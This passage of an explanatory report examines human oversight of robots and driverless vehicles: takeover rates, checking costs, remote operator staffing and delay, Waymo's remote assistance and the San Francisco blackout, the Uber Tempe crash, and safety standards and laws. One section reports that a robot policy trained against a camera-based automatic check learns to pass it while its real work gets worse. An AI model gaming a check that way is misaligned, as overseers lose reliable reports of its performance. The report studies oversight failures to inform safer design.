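| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | 50% more items per hour |
| Assembling boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | Twice as many boxes per hour |
| Folding mixed laundry | 450 | 287 | Output more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Making espresso | 414 | 429 | Output more than doubled, failures roughly halved |

The final policy succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except mixed laundry. It made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. A long run can include failed attempts, as with Dyna's napkins.

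Amin and colleagues report human help in attempts rather than hours. The box test allowed ten minutes per attempt, so if the corrected attempts took that long, an operator spent about 120 hours watching and correcting over the two rounds. The T-shirt result suggests that a robot can sometimes improve without takeovers once it is fairly good. By then the robot was working at nearly the expert's speed, and the expert found it hard to correct. But people still judged the outcomes, and Amin and colleagues write that their system also needs people to reset the scene between attempts.

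### Who gets the credit for a rescued job

Suppose a robot attempts 100 jobs. It completes 80 alone, finishes 15 with a person's help, and fails at 5. The company could truthfully advertise a 95% success rate for its service, but the robot's own success rate is 80%. A buyer who removed the operator because of the 95% figure would have 20 failures instead of 5.

Crediting the robot with jobs that a person rescued also damages its training. If a glass starts to slip, a person takes over and saves it, and someone marks the attempt as a success, a value function trained on that recording will predict that a slipping glass usually ends well. It will then rate the robot's careless grip too highly. An alarm based on the same predictions would not go off in the situations where people had been most useful.

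RECAP's count of steps offers some protection because a slow rescue makes the earlier mistake look serious, but a quick, skilful rescue can still make it look minor. A safer approach is to record who was in control at every moment and, when judging the policy, to count its attempt as having failed at the takeover. Figure scored safety interventions this way in its 30-home test. The person's movements can still serve as good examples.

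Nervous operators sometimes take over when the robot would have managed, so counting every takeover as a failure makes the robot look somewhat worse than it is. This is less serious than making the robot look better than it is. A company can estimate the size of the error by letting the robot continue in a sample of cases where a mistake would do no harm.

### From controlling to checking

A falling takeover rate can overstate the reduction in human work, because people may still have to check the robots' results. In a hypothetical laundry company, robots do 1,000 jobs a day. People take over in 10% of them, for two minutes each, and spend 15 seconds checking the result of every job. They therefore spend 200 minutes a day on control and 250 on checking. Later, the fleet does 10,000 jobs a day and needs a takeover in only 1%. Control still takes 200 minutes, but checking now takes 2,500. The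 takeover rate has fallen by 90%, while human time per job has fallen by only 40% and total human work has grown sixfold.

The company would probably check only a sample. But the sample has to include jobs in which the robot raised no alarm, because those are where the missed failures are. By the rule of three, the company would have to inspect about 3,000 of these jobs without finding a fault to show that fewer than one in 1,000 went wrong. At 15 seconds each, that would take 12.5 hours. The company would have to repeat the audit and recalibrate the detector after each significant change to the policy.

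Software can take over some of the checking. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) warns that an automatic check can miss whatever its sensors don't measure, and that training can then reinforce the error. A check that uses a camera above the table, for example, might pass a towel with a crumpled underside. If the robot learns from that result, it will produce more crumpled undersides, and its measured success rate will go up. Someone therefore has to compare the automatic results with the towels from time to time. More practice alone doesn't solve this. The paper cites earlier research in which adding data from robots working alone often brought modest gains that levelled off, and sometimes made the policy worse.

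Checking a robot's work is easier to organise than controlling the robot, because a person can do it hours later and from anywhere, and one label can improve every robot in the fleet. Checking therefore favours large companies over small ones. A firm with 10,000 identical jobs a day can spread the cost of an audit across all of them, but a household robot doing a hundred different chores produces only a few examples of each, and only the owner is there to check them.

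## Remote operators: staffing, delay and attention

A robot stuck with a plate in its hand needs help immediately, while someone can check its folded towels hours later. A company with robots at many sites can't keep a person beside each one, so it sends their requests for help to remote operators, sometimes in another country. The labour this saves depends on how long each request takes to handle and how many arrive at once, and the safety it adds depends on what operators can notice and do from a distance.

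### One call for help

Suppose a kitchen robot is loading a dishwasher when a plate jams in the rack. Once the robot detects the problem, it has to reach a state it can hold while it waits. It should stop pushing, keep its grip and stay still rather than cut the power, which might make the arm sag and drop the plate. This is harder for a car, because stopping in a traffic lane creates a new hazard. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that if nobody answers one of Aurora's driverless trucks, it carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

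The system then looks for a person who is free and qualified. That person opens the camera images and has to work out what the robot was doing, what it is holding and whether anyone is nearby. They may be seeing this kitchen for the first time, a few seconds after helping in a different one.

The operator then either gives advice, such as "pull the plate out and try the next slot", or takes over the arm. Handing back control also needs care. If the operator has left the plate on the counter, a robot that resumes its old plan will push an empty gripper into the rack. The controller must also start from the arm's present position, or the arm will jump back to where it was before the takeover.

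A company that counts only the time an operator spends steering will therefore underestimate the work. Finding the person, understanding the scene and handing back control can easily take longer than moving the plate.

### What delay does to steering and to advice

A picture takes time to reach the operator, and a command takes time to return. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, a response takes effect at least half a second after the event, even if the operator reacts instantly. In that time a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres.

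Delay also disrupts ordinary movements. Suppose an operator moves a robot hand towards a cup at 10 centimetres a second and lets go of the controls when the picture shows the fingers at the rim. The hand is already 2.5 cm further on than the picture shows, and it moves another 2.5 cm before the stop command arrives. The operator reverses, and may overshoot in the other direction. People cope by making a small movement, waiting for the picture to catch up, then making another. This is safer but slow, since half-second waits after 40 small movements add 20 seconds.

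*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven US companies that run driverless vehicles, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The average one-way delays that companies gave the senator ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. May Mobility reported an average of 100–140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

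Most of these companies, however, use remote assistance rather than remote driving. Staff advise the vehicle, which brakes and steers using its own sensors. Delay matters less for this kind of help because advice such as "go round the parked truck on the left" stays true for many seconds. Waymo's letter to Markey describes a robotaxi that received a suggested path but waited because a cyclist was about to ride into that path.

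Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. An operator can take control only when the car is stationary or nearly so, and can't exceed 10 miles an hour. At that speed, the car moves 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay, so the limit makes the delay less dangerous. Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but said in February 2026 that staff had never used it outside training.

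Advice can also go out of date. An answer about whether a lane is closed for roadworks will probably hold for hours, but an answer about whether a junction is clear may be wrong by the time it arrives. Markey's office worries about vehicles that need guidance in sudden danger. Waymo replies that it doesn't use remote assistance to avoid collisions. This division of work is sensible, but it means remote staff offer no protection against the fastest accidents.

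### How many robots one person can serve

Roboticists call the number of robots that one person can look after the fan-out. If a robot runs unaided for an average time *U* and each intervention takes an average time *H*, the simplest estimate is

robots per operator = *U*/*H* + 1

If each robot can work unaided for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, one operator can handle 11 robots. While the first robot works, the operator can help the other ten for a minute each, then return to the first just as it stops.

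The estimate is sensitive to the time an operator spends on each request beyond giving help. If an operator needs 30 seconds to understand each new scene before giving a minute of help, the result falls to 10/1.5 + 1 = 7.7, so one person can look after only seven robots.

The formula also assumes that the robots call in turn. Real calls come at random, so several robots may stop together and then none for a while. The standard queueing model for a fixed group of machines assumes exponential times, which means that a robot's chance of stopping in the next minute doesn't depend on how long it has been running. With *N* robots and one operator, the probability that *n* of them are stopped is

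P(*n*) = P(0) × *N*!/(*N* − *n*)! × (*H*/*U*)ⁿ

The probabilities for *n* from 0 to 11 must add up to 1, which makes P(0) about 0.16. The operator is therefore idle 16% of the time and busy 84%, handling 0.84 calls a minute. Each working robot calls once every 10 minutes on average, so 0.84 calls a minute must come from 8.4 working robots. The other 2.6 are stopped, on average, with 0.84 being helped and about 1.8 waiting. At 0.84 calls a minute, the average wait is about 2 minutes.

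| Arrangement | Robots working, on average | Average wait before help starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 operator, 11 robots, calls in perfect turn | 10 of 11 | None |
| 1 operator, 11 robots, random calls | 8.4 of 11 | 2 min 9 s |
| 1 operator, 6 robots, random calls | 5.2 of 6 | 38 s |
| 2 operators sharing 22 robots, random calls | 17.6 of 22 | 1 min 29 s |

A company can shorten the wait by giving each operator fewer robots, which costs more, or by letting operators share a larger group of robots. Sharing works because one operator can take a call while another is busy. It favours large fleets, but the person who answers is less likely to know the site.

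Neither remedy helps much if one event stops all the robots. If 11 robots call one operator at the same moment, the last waits 10 minutes. The model treats calls from different robots as unrelated, but robots in one warehouse share lighting, a network and software.

### Waymo's remote staff

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, is the best-documented example of a few people supporting many machines. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The agents work from a common pool rather than watching particular cars. When a car sends a question, an agent answers it, usually within seconds, and then returns to the pool.

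About half of the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. According to Waymo's letter, their tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. A specialised team based entirely in the United States handles collisions, the police and towing. Markey's office objects that the overseas agents hold Philippine rather than US driving licences and have slower connections. The median one-way delay is 250 milliseconds for agents in the Philippines and 150 for those in the United States, which matters little if they are advising on things that don't move.

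Waymo declined to tell the senator its ratio of operators to vehicles, but its totals imply about 43 vehicles for each agent on duty. That overstates the load, because not every car is on the road at once. Agent time per ride is a better measure. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the cars give more than 400,000 rides in that time, so each ride takes at most 1.8 minutes of an agent's time on average, far less than a taxi driver spends. This figure leaves out the staff who talk to passengers and the crews who collect stranded cars.

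All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026. That shows progress on one kind of problem, but these figures are shares, so the total number of interactions could still have risen.

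Waymo also claims, based on its own analysis, that its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over their first 127 million driverless miles. If this figure is roughly right, the cars' automatic responses and occasional human advice are enough for good safety in the places where Waymo operates, without a person watching each car.

Waymo's operation has changed since February. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled about 4,500 vehicles in November, after 11 had driven into closed freeway lanes since the start of October. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California barred Waymo from the state's freeways and that the company stopped using freeways nationwide while it worked on a remedy. Remote agents who step in only when a car requests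 help can't help one that misreads a row of cones without detecting any uncertainty.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they sometimes also send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. It adds that Waymo introduced this precaution when its fleet was smaller.

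In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) describes how the arrangement broke down. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and the cars coped for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level and responses slowed. Some cars added to the congestion as they waited for a response at junctions where the signals were out. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm.

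Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. If all of them had sent a request at once, and 70 otherwise idle agents had answered each one in 30 seconds, the last car would have waited about six minutes. By then, many of the others would have reached another dark junction and sent another request.

The filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of which Waymo attributes to ordinary traffic rather than dark signals. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have confused stops with cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, which agrees with the filing. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and firefighters were blocked on the way to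 two fires, including the one at the substation.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked more like an "operational management failure" than a software failure in the cars. It was reasonable for each car to request help when unsure, but nobody had planned properly for hundreds of cars making the same request on the same evening. Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order. An agent who sees one car at a time can't easily work out that order.

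Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden increases in questions about dark signals. Its staff can also mark a whole district as blacked out, which gives every car there the same information and reduces the number of questions. Asking fewer questions may well be the right response to a shortage of human attention, since Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. An outsider can't judge how much safety the confirmations added without knowing how often an agent's answer changed what a car did, and Waymo withheld that figure from the Senate.

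Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. A company that does this early enough can keep the queue short when calls surge, but it will provide fewer rides.

### NEO: a remote operator in the living room

Owners of 1X's home robot NEO can book a remote expert for jobs unfamiliar to the robot. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the expert is a 1X employee in the United States who wears a virtual-reality headset and steers the 168 cm, 30 kg robot. In an early demonstration for journalists, a person controlled all of NEO's movements. The robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher.

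An hour of teleoperation takes an hour of an operator's time. *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reports that people can subscribe to NEO for $499 a month instead of buying it. If an operator costs $20 an hour, the subscription would pay for about 25 hours of teleoperation a month, with nothing left over for the robot. The business therefore depends on NEO soon doing most of its work without an operator.

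Booking avoids the queueing problem, because 1X can spread appointments over the day. But owners can't book help in advance for accidents such as spills, and the privacy rules make urgent help harder. SMARTmania reports that an expert can't connect until the owner admits them by voice or phone, and that lights around the robot's ears change colour while a person is in control. 1X promises to blur people in the camera images and lets owners mark rooms as off limits. Other private things, such as letters on a table, would still be visible, and the robot can't clean a room it may not enter. If NEO got into trouble with a hot pan while its owner was out, an expert would need the owner's permission before connecting. 1X has avoided part of this problem by blocking cooking at first.

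Deliveries had not yet begun in either account. Mielnik wrote in July 2026 that NEO should reach American homes at the end of the year. SMARTmania says that a California factory is already producing the robots, but that customers elsewhere will have to wait until at least 2027.

1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, accepts that NEO will need some teleoperation at first. In Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X*, he also predicts that teleoperation will "never disappear", citing his own use of a NEO to attend meetings while he is travelling. Even after robots can work without human help, people may still steer them to take part in things somewhere else.

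### Bainbridge's ironies and the problem of watching

Unlike Waymo's agents, who answer questions, many supervisors have to watch a machine that usually works and notice when it doesn't. People do this badly. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. The task was easy, but within half an hour they were missing more of them.

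Lisanne Bainbridge, also a psychologist, observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers of industrial systems automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts that the designers don't know how to automate. An operator in a chemical plant, for example, has to monitor the automatic controls and take over if they fail. Monitoring is hard for the reason Mackworth found. Taking over is hard because skills fade without practice, and because someone who hasn't been running the plant doesn't have its recent history in mind. Good automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so the operator has to take over when the plant is in its worst condition.

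Her last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training that person. An operator whose robot stops twice a year, rather than every 10 minutes, gets little practice and may face an unfamiliar emergency with rusty skills.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who supervise AI agents show the same decline and lose situation awareness, the grasp of what is happening and what it means. Their evidence comes mostly from software and office work. For physical machines, the closest experiments are on cars. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when asked to do so without an emergency. A safe design has to allow enough time for the slowest drivers, so it can't be based on the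 average.

Operators can also fail to act on a danger they are looking at. For *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues put 76 people in a car that drove itself reliably around a test track for about half an hour. The researchers had told them that the system had limits and that they were responsible for supervising it. The car then failed to react to an obstacle in its lane, either a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Twenty-one people hit it even though they were looking at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but many had come to expect the car to deal with whatever they saw. A camera that checks where an operator is looking would not detect this over-trust.

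### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. The software repeatedly reclassified her, from a vehicle to a bicycle to an unknown object, and discarded its record of her movement each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

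The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking by one second in such cases, to avoid sudden stops for false alarms, and relied on the operator to act. It had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. The operator had spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road, mostly at her phone, and looked up about a second before the collision.

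The investigators said the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. They also blamed Uber for assessing the risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about their complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. It recorded video of its operators but rarely checked the footage.

An attentive operator would probably have had time to prevent the crash. But Uber had removed two automatic protections, relying on the operator to replace them, and had given the operator a task that people are known to do badly. Having an overseer may have made the car more dangerous than it would have been with its factory braking switched on. The overseer's presence also affected who took the blame. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors had decided years earlier that they had no basis for charging the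 company.

### When an overseer adds no safety

Suppose a machine would do something dangerous in a fraction *f* of cases. The overseer prevents a share *c* of these, but makes a mistake that turns a share *w* of the safe cases into dangerous ones. The total is then

*f*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *f*)*w*

An overseer reduces the rate of harm only if *fc* is greater than (1 − *f*)*w*, where *f* is the share of cases in which the machine is dangerous, *c* is the share of those the overseer catches, and *w* is the share of safe cases in which the overseer makes a harmful mistake. If the machine is dangerous in one case in 1,000 and the overseer catches half of those, a harmful mistake in one safe case in 2,000 cancels almost all of the benefit. As the machine improves, *f* shrinks, so an overseer who used to reduce harm can start to increase it without getting any worse at the job. The language models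 that supervised a robot arm had this problem when they overrode good movements on familiar tasks.

A Waymo agent made this sort of mistake in Austin on 12 January 2026. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

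Markey's office asks whether this agent held a US licence. The agent was working in Novi, Michigan, so moving the overseas jobs to America would not have prevented the mistake. The office makes a better point about the companies' assurance that their vehicles will reject dangerous advice. Although a car can refuse to drive into a cyclist its sensors have detected, it is much less able to reject a wrong answer about something it was unsure of. Waymo's software was also to blame, since most of the school bus violations federal regulators are examining happened after an update meant to stop them.

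An overseer also needs enough time, information and authority to change the outcome. Pressing a takeover button a second before a collision achieves little, and Zhu and Cai warn against treating such a button as proof of effective control.

### Designs that help

If a machine reliably recognises trouble, having it call a person avoids much of the problem of watching. The wording of the call can then affect the person's decision. May Mobility and Motional let their vehicles propose a plan for an agent to approve. This is quick, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to agree with a machine's decision if they see it before making their own. For risky choices, a system could show the agent the scene first and its own plan afterwards. It could also make the more dangerous mistake harder to make. For example, one agent might be enough to keep a car waiting behind a school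 bus, while driving on would require a second agent to agree.

Companies can measure how often supervisors notice failures. Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and shows how many they miss. A robot company could do the same with recorded or simulated failures. If an operator caught 45 of 50, the company could estimate *c*, and adding safe scenes would let it estimate *w* too. Waymo already trains its agents on playbacks of real events, retrains them every six months and withdraws their certification immediately after a mistake. Such practice also partly addresses Bainbridge's worry that skills fade.

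Breaks vary widely. May Mobility's agents get a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, with breaks away from their desks. Mackworth's result is more worrying for a quiet night shift, when an operator may do nothing for hours before a difficult call. It doesn't show that 12 hours is too long for someone who handles a steady flow of calls.

The most dependable designs rely less on the operator. A robot that can hold a safe position for several minutes gives a slow operator time to understand the scene. A speed limit reduces the harm from a late decision, and an automatic protective stop still works if the operator is looking at a phone. In Tempe, Uber instead weakened the automatic protection because an operator was in the car.

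## What safety standards and laws require of the human

Unlike Uber, the engineers who write safety standards for industrial machines assume that people will often react too late, so they require automatic protection against the fastest dangers whether or not anyone is supervising.

### Safety functions and separation distance

One common safety function stops a robot arm when a laser scanner near the floor detects anything in the area around the arm, whatever the arm's policy is doing. The scanner doesn't have to identify what it detects. Two circuits usually carry the stop signal and monitor each other, and the arm stops if their signals differ.

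Because the parts are simple, engineers can use their known failure rates to calculate how often the protection will fail. Performance level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Showing that a learned policy is that reliable would take millions of hours of trials.

The scanner also has to detect people early enough. Suppose someone walks towards an arm at 1.6 metres a second while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre a second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react. The arm then takes 0.4 seconds to stop and travels another 0.2 m. The smallest safe distance at the moment of detection is

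person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + stopping travel

= 1.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1 m

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses a version of this formula that adds margins for errors in the measured positions and for how far a hand can reach into the scanned area before the scanner detects it.

Each extra second of reaction time adds 2.6 m. If a person needs one second to notice the danger and press a stop button, the distances are:

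| What triggers the stop | Reaction time | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic sensor | 0.1 s | 1.1 m |
| Person beside the robot | 1 s | 3.4 m |
| Remote operator, with a delay of 250 ms each way | 1.5 s | 4.7 m |

Many kitchens are less than 4.7 m long, so a remote operator could not protect someone in such a kitchen from an arm moving at this speed. Slowing the arm helps more. With the same braking strength, an arm moving at 0.5 metres a second stops in 0.2 seconds, after travelling 0.05 m, which reduces the distance required with the automatic sensor to about 0.6 m.

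That is still too far for a robot to hand someone a mug. For close work, engineers limit how hard the robot can press on or hit a person, with different limits for different parts of the person's body. Humanoid Liability, an unofficial website, reports that ISO has moved these limits into ISO 10218-2:2025, part of its main standard for industrial robots. The limits make a bump from the arm tolerable but don't stop hot tea from scalding someone.

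### Why a humanoid can't simply switch off

The simplest way to stop a robot arm on a bench is to cut its power, because brakes then lock the joints. A humanoid stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so it falls when its power is cut. If a rigid pole as tall as 1X's NEO (168 cm) tipped over, its top would hit the floor at about 7 metres a second. A limp robot would crumple instead, but its 30 kg would still land on whatever was beneath it.

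Engineers also use two gentler kinds of stop, in which the machine brakes under control and then either cuts its power or stays powered. A humanoid could kneel before switching off, or stand still and keep balancing. Both stops depend on the balance controller, the joint sensors and the battery, so a fault in any of these could make the robot fall. If the balance controller is a learned policy, as it is in Figure's humanoid, a safe stop depends on that policy, even though safety functions are supposed to work without it.

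The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It allows a powered stop if the machine monitors and maintains its standstill. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, and it can trigger protective movements where necessary. A power failure must not lead to a hazardous situation, and a machine must be stable enough not to fall over. A humanoid whose battery fails beside a child would have trouble meeting those last requirements. Its maker could add a reserve battery and self-locking knees, make the robot very light, or keep people out of its reach.

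A detailed standard would help, because EU law presumes that manufacturers who follow an officially recognised standard meet the legal requirements it covers. IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional association, found that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed or stable without active balancing. In a proposal for a new standard, BSI, the British standards body, noted that ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around, that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance actively, and that ISO 13482, for service robots, excludes industrial settings.

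Development of the new standard, ISO 25785-1, began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a parts supplier in the working group. By mid-2026 the standard was a committee draft, an early stage at which requirements can still change. Humanoid Liability estimates publication in 2027.

ISO's draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers only industrial environments, so it won't settle what a humanoid may do at home. A related ISO draft defines these environments as workplaces where the public has restricted access or none. Household robots come under ISO 13482, which dates from 2014. ISO's *Robotics* (2024) is a draft of its replacement.

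### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

For high-risk AI systems, the EU AI Act makes human oversight a design requirement. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand the system's limits and monitor how it is working
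- remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state

Article 14 therefore requires that people be able to oversee a robot, but it doesn't require them to approve its movements or watch it continuously. It does require approval for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

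Article 26 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, separately requires the company using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is a better safeguard than a stop button alone, but people are bad at watching machines that usually work, so they may still miss failures. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warns that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

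Most robots will not come under Article 14 of the AI Act directly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, moved machinery to a part of the Act where only a few provisions apply, and these do not include Article 14 or Article 26. The European Commission must add equivalent health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace risks, manufacturers should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

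The Commission has to carry over the requirements in Article 14 but not those in Article 26. The Machinery Regulation mainly governs manufacturers, and employers have other duties under workplace safety law. A family that buys a robot has no comparable duty to appoint a trained overseer.

The Omnibus also set new dates for the high-risk rules that remain in the AI Act. They apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in other regulated products, such as medical devices. A robot used for one of the sensitive purposes could still come under Article 14 itself.

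Many robots may not count as high-risk. For AI in products, that category depends on whether the AI is a safety component or is itself the regulated product, and on whether the law requires an outside body to assess the product. The Machinery Regulation lists machine-learned safety components for stricter assessment. A VLA that only folds towels, within limits enforced by a conventional safety function, could well fall outside the category. Lawyers may dispute this if a malfunction of the VLA could injure someone.

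### The supervisor in the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation has rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which it defines as machinery that can perform all its essential safety functions without constant interaction from an operator. Such a machine must either work in a protected enclosure or detect nearby people, animals and obstacles, and some machines must do both.

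Where relevant, the machine must also have a supervisory function, a remote link through which a person receives information and alerts. The supervisor can use this link only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. These commands work only while the supervisor can see the working area, directly or on a screen, and the machine's protective devices are operating. The machine must carry out its safety functions itself, even when the supervisor gives an order. CEMA, which represents farm machinery makers, describes the supervisor's role as monitoring the robot in autonomous mode.

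The most natural reading of the regulation is that the link between the machine and its supervisor must stay on and be able to alert the supervisor, who can do other things between alerts. The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is inactive, which could suggest constant supervision, but the regulation defines that function as "remote non permanent surveillance". A warehouse could therefore run a robot with nobody looking at it, but only while the connection is working.

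A supervisor can't use this function to free a jammed plate by steering the robot's arm, because that would be remote control, which the regulation covers under other rules. Remote-controlled mobile machines must stop automatically if the person loses control or if no valid signal arrives within a set time. A company that combines autonomy with teleoperation would have to design for both sets of rules.

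Fixed robots don't need a supervisory function. A machine in automatic mode can start, and restart after a stoppage, without anyone intervening if this creates no hazard. A pair of robot arms folding napkins behind a guard could legally run all night in an empty building. The arms would still need a way to be stopped and usually an emergency stop, which the regulation calls "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them".

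The regulation also requires a machine that changes its own behaviour through learning to stay within its defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operators may alter safety settings in a way that could create a hazard, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. These requirements fit a robot with one job much better than one whose owner can ask it to do anything.

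The regulation might not cover a home robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that come under EU rules on electrical or radio equipment, and the maker of a humanoid that washes dishes could argue that the robot is such an appliance. It also excludes cars, which have their own laws.

### Driverless cars in Britain and California

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A car that is safe only if someone is watching and ready to take the wheel would therefore not qualify as self-driving.

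The Act provides for two arrangements. In the first, a "user-in-charge" sits where they could drive but doesn't have to watch the road. The car can issue a demand for this person to take over, giving them enough time to do so. While the car drives itself, the user is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives, but can lose that immunity by ignoring the demand.

In the second, the car needs no such person. A licensed operator, normally a company, has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The Act leaves much of the detail, including what the operator's staff must do, to later regulations. The government expects the full scheme to be in force in the second half of 2027.

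In both arrangements, another company is responsible for how an authorised car drives. Regulators can penalise that company or withdraw the car's authorisation. Withholding safety information from regulators, or giving them false information, can be a crime, including for senior managers.

California comes closer to requiring someone to be on call. Its 2018 rules required companies testing cars with nobody inside to keep a two-way communication link between each car and a remote operator, and to monitor the car's status continuously. The rules did not require anyone to watch the road through each car's cameras or be able to steer remotely, so Waymo could run a commercial service with far fewer remote agents than cars.

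The law AB 1777, in effect since July 2026, adds duties towards the public. Each driverless car must have a device that lets emergency workers talk to a remote person, and the company must keep an emergency telephone line open. When officials tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, the company has two minutes to direct them to leave or avoid the area. Police can also send the manufacturer a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, so they no longer need a driver to hold responsible for the offence.

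These duties suit the San Francisco power cut better than a requirement to watch each car would have. Firefighters facing a blocked road needed someone who could move the cars. Assigning a person to watch each car would have cost far more, and that person might not have had the authority to clear a whole district.

### The FDA and surgical robots

People keep closer control in surgery, although no American rule sets a maximum level of autonomy for surgical robots. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a manufacturer can sell a device for a stated use. States license surgeons, and hospitals decide who can operate there. The FDA has told patients that robotically assisted systems such as the da Vinci are not really robots, because they can't perform surgery without direct human control.

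That description doesn't fit every device the agency has cleared. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (2024), Lee, Baker and colleagues classified 49 robots cleared between 2015 and 2023. They put 86% in a category where the robot only assists and the surgeon stays in control, and 6% in "conditional autonomy", where the robot can propose a plan and carry it out once a surgeon approves it.

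The TSolution One surgical robot cuts bone for a knee replacement along a path that the surgeon approved beforehand, while the surgeon watches and can stop it. Bone suits advance planning because it keeps its shape, and staff can scan it and clamp it in place. A plan for operating on a gallbladder may become wrong within a minute because the organ moves and stretches.

The FDA clears most surgical robots for the American market by finding them substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. A robot that removed gallbladders by itself, as the one tested on pig organs might eventually do, would have no obvious equivalent. Its maker would probably need new clinical evidence and would have to persuade the agency that the surgeon's role kept patients safe.

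### Approving, watching, stopping and answering

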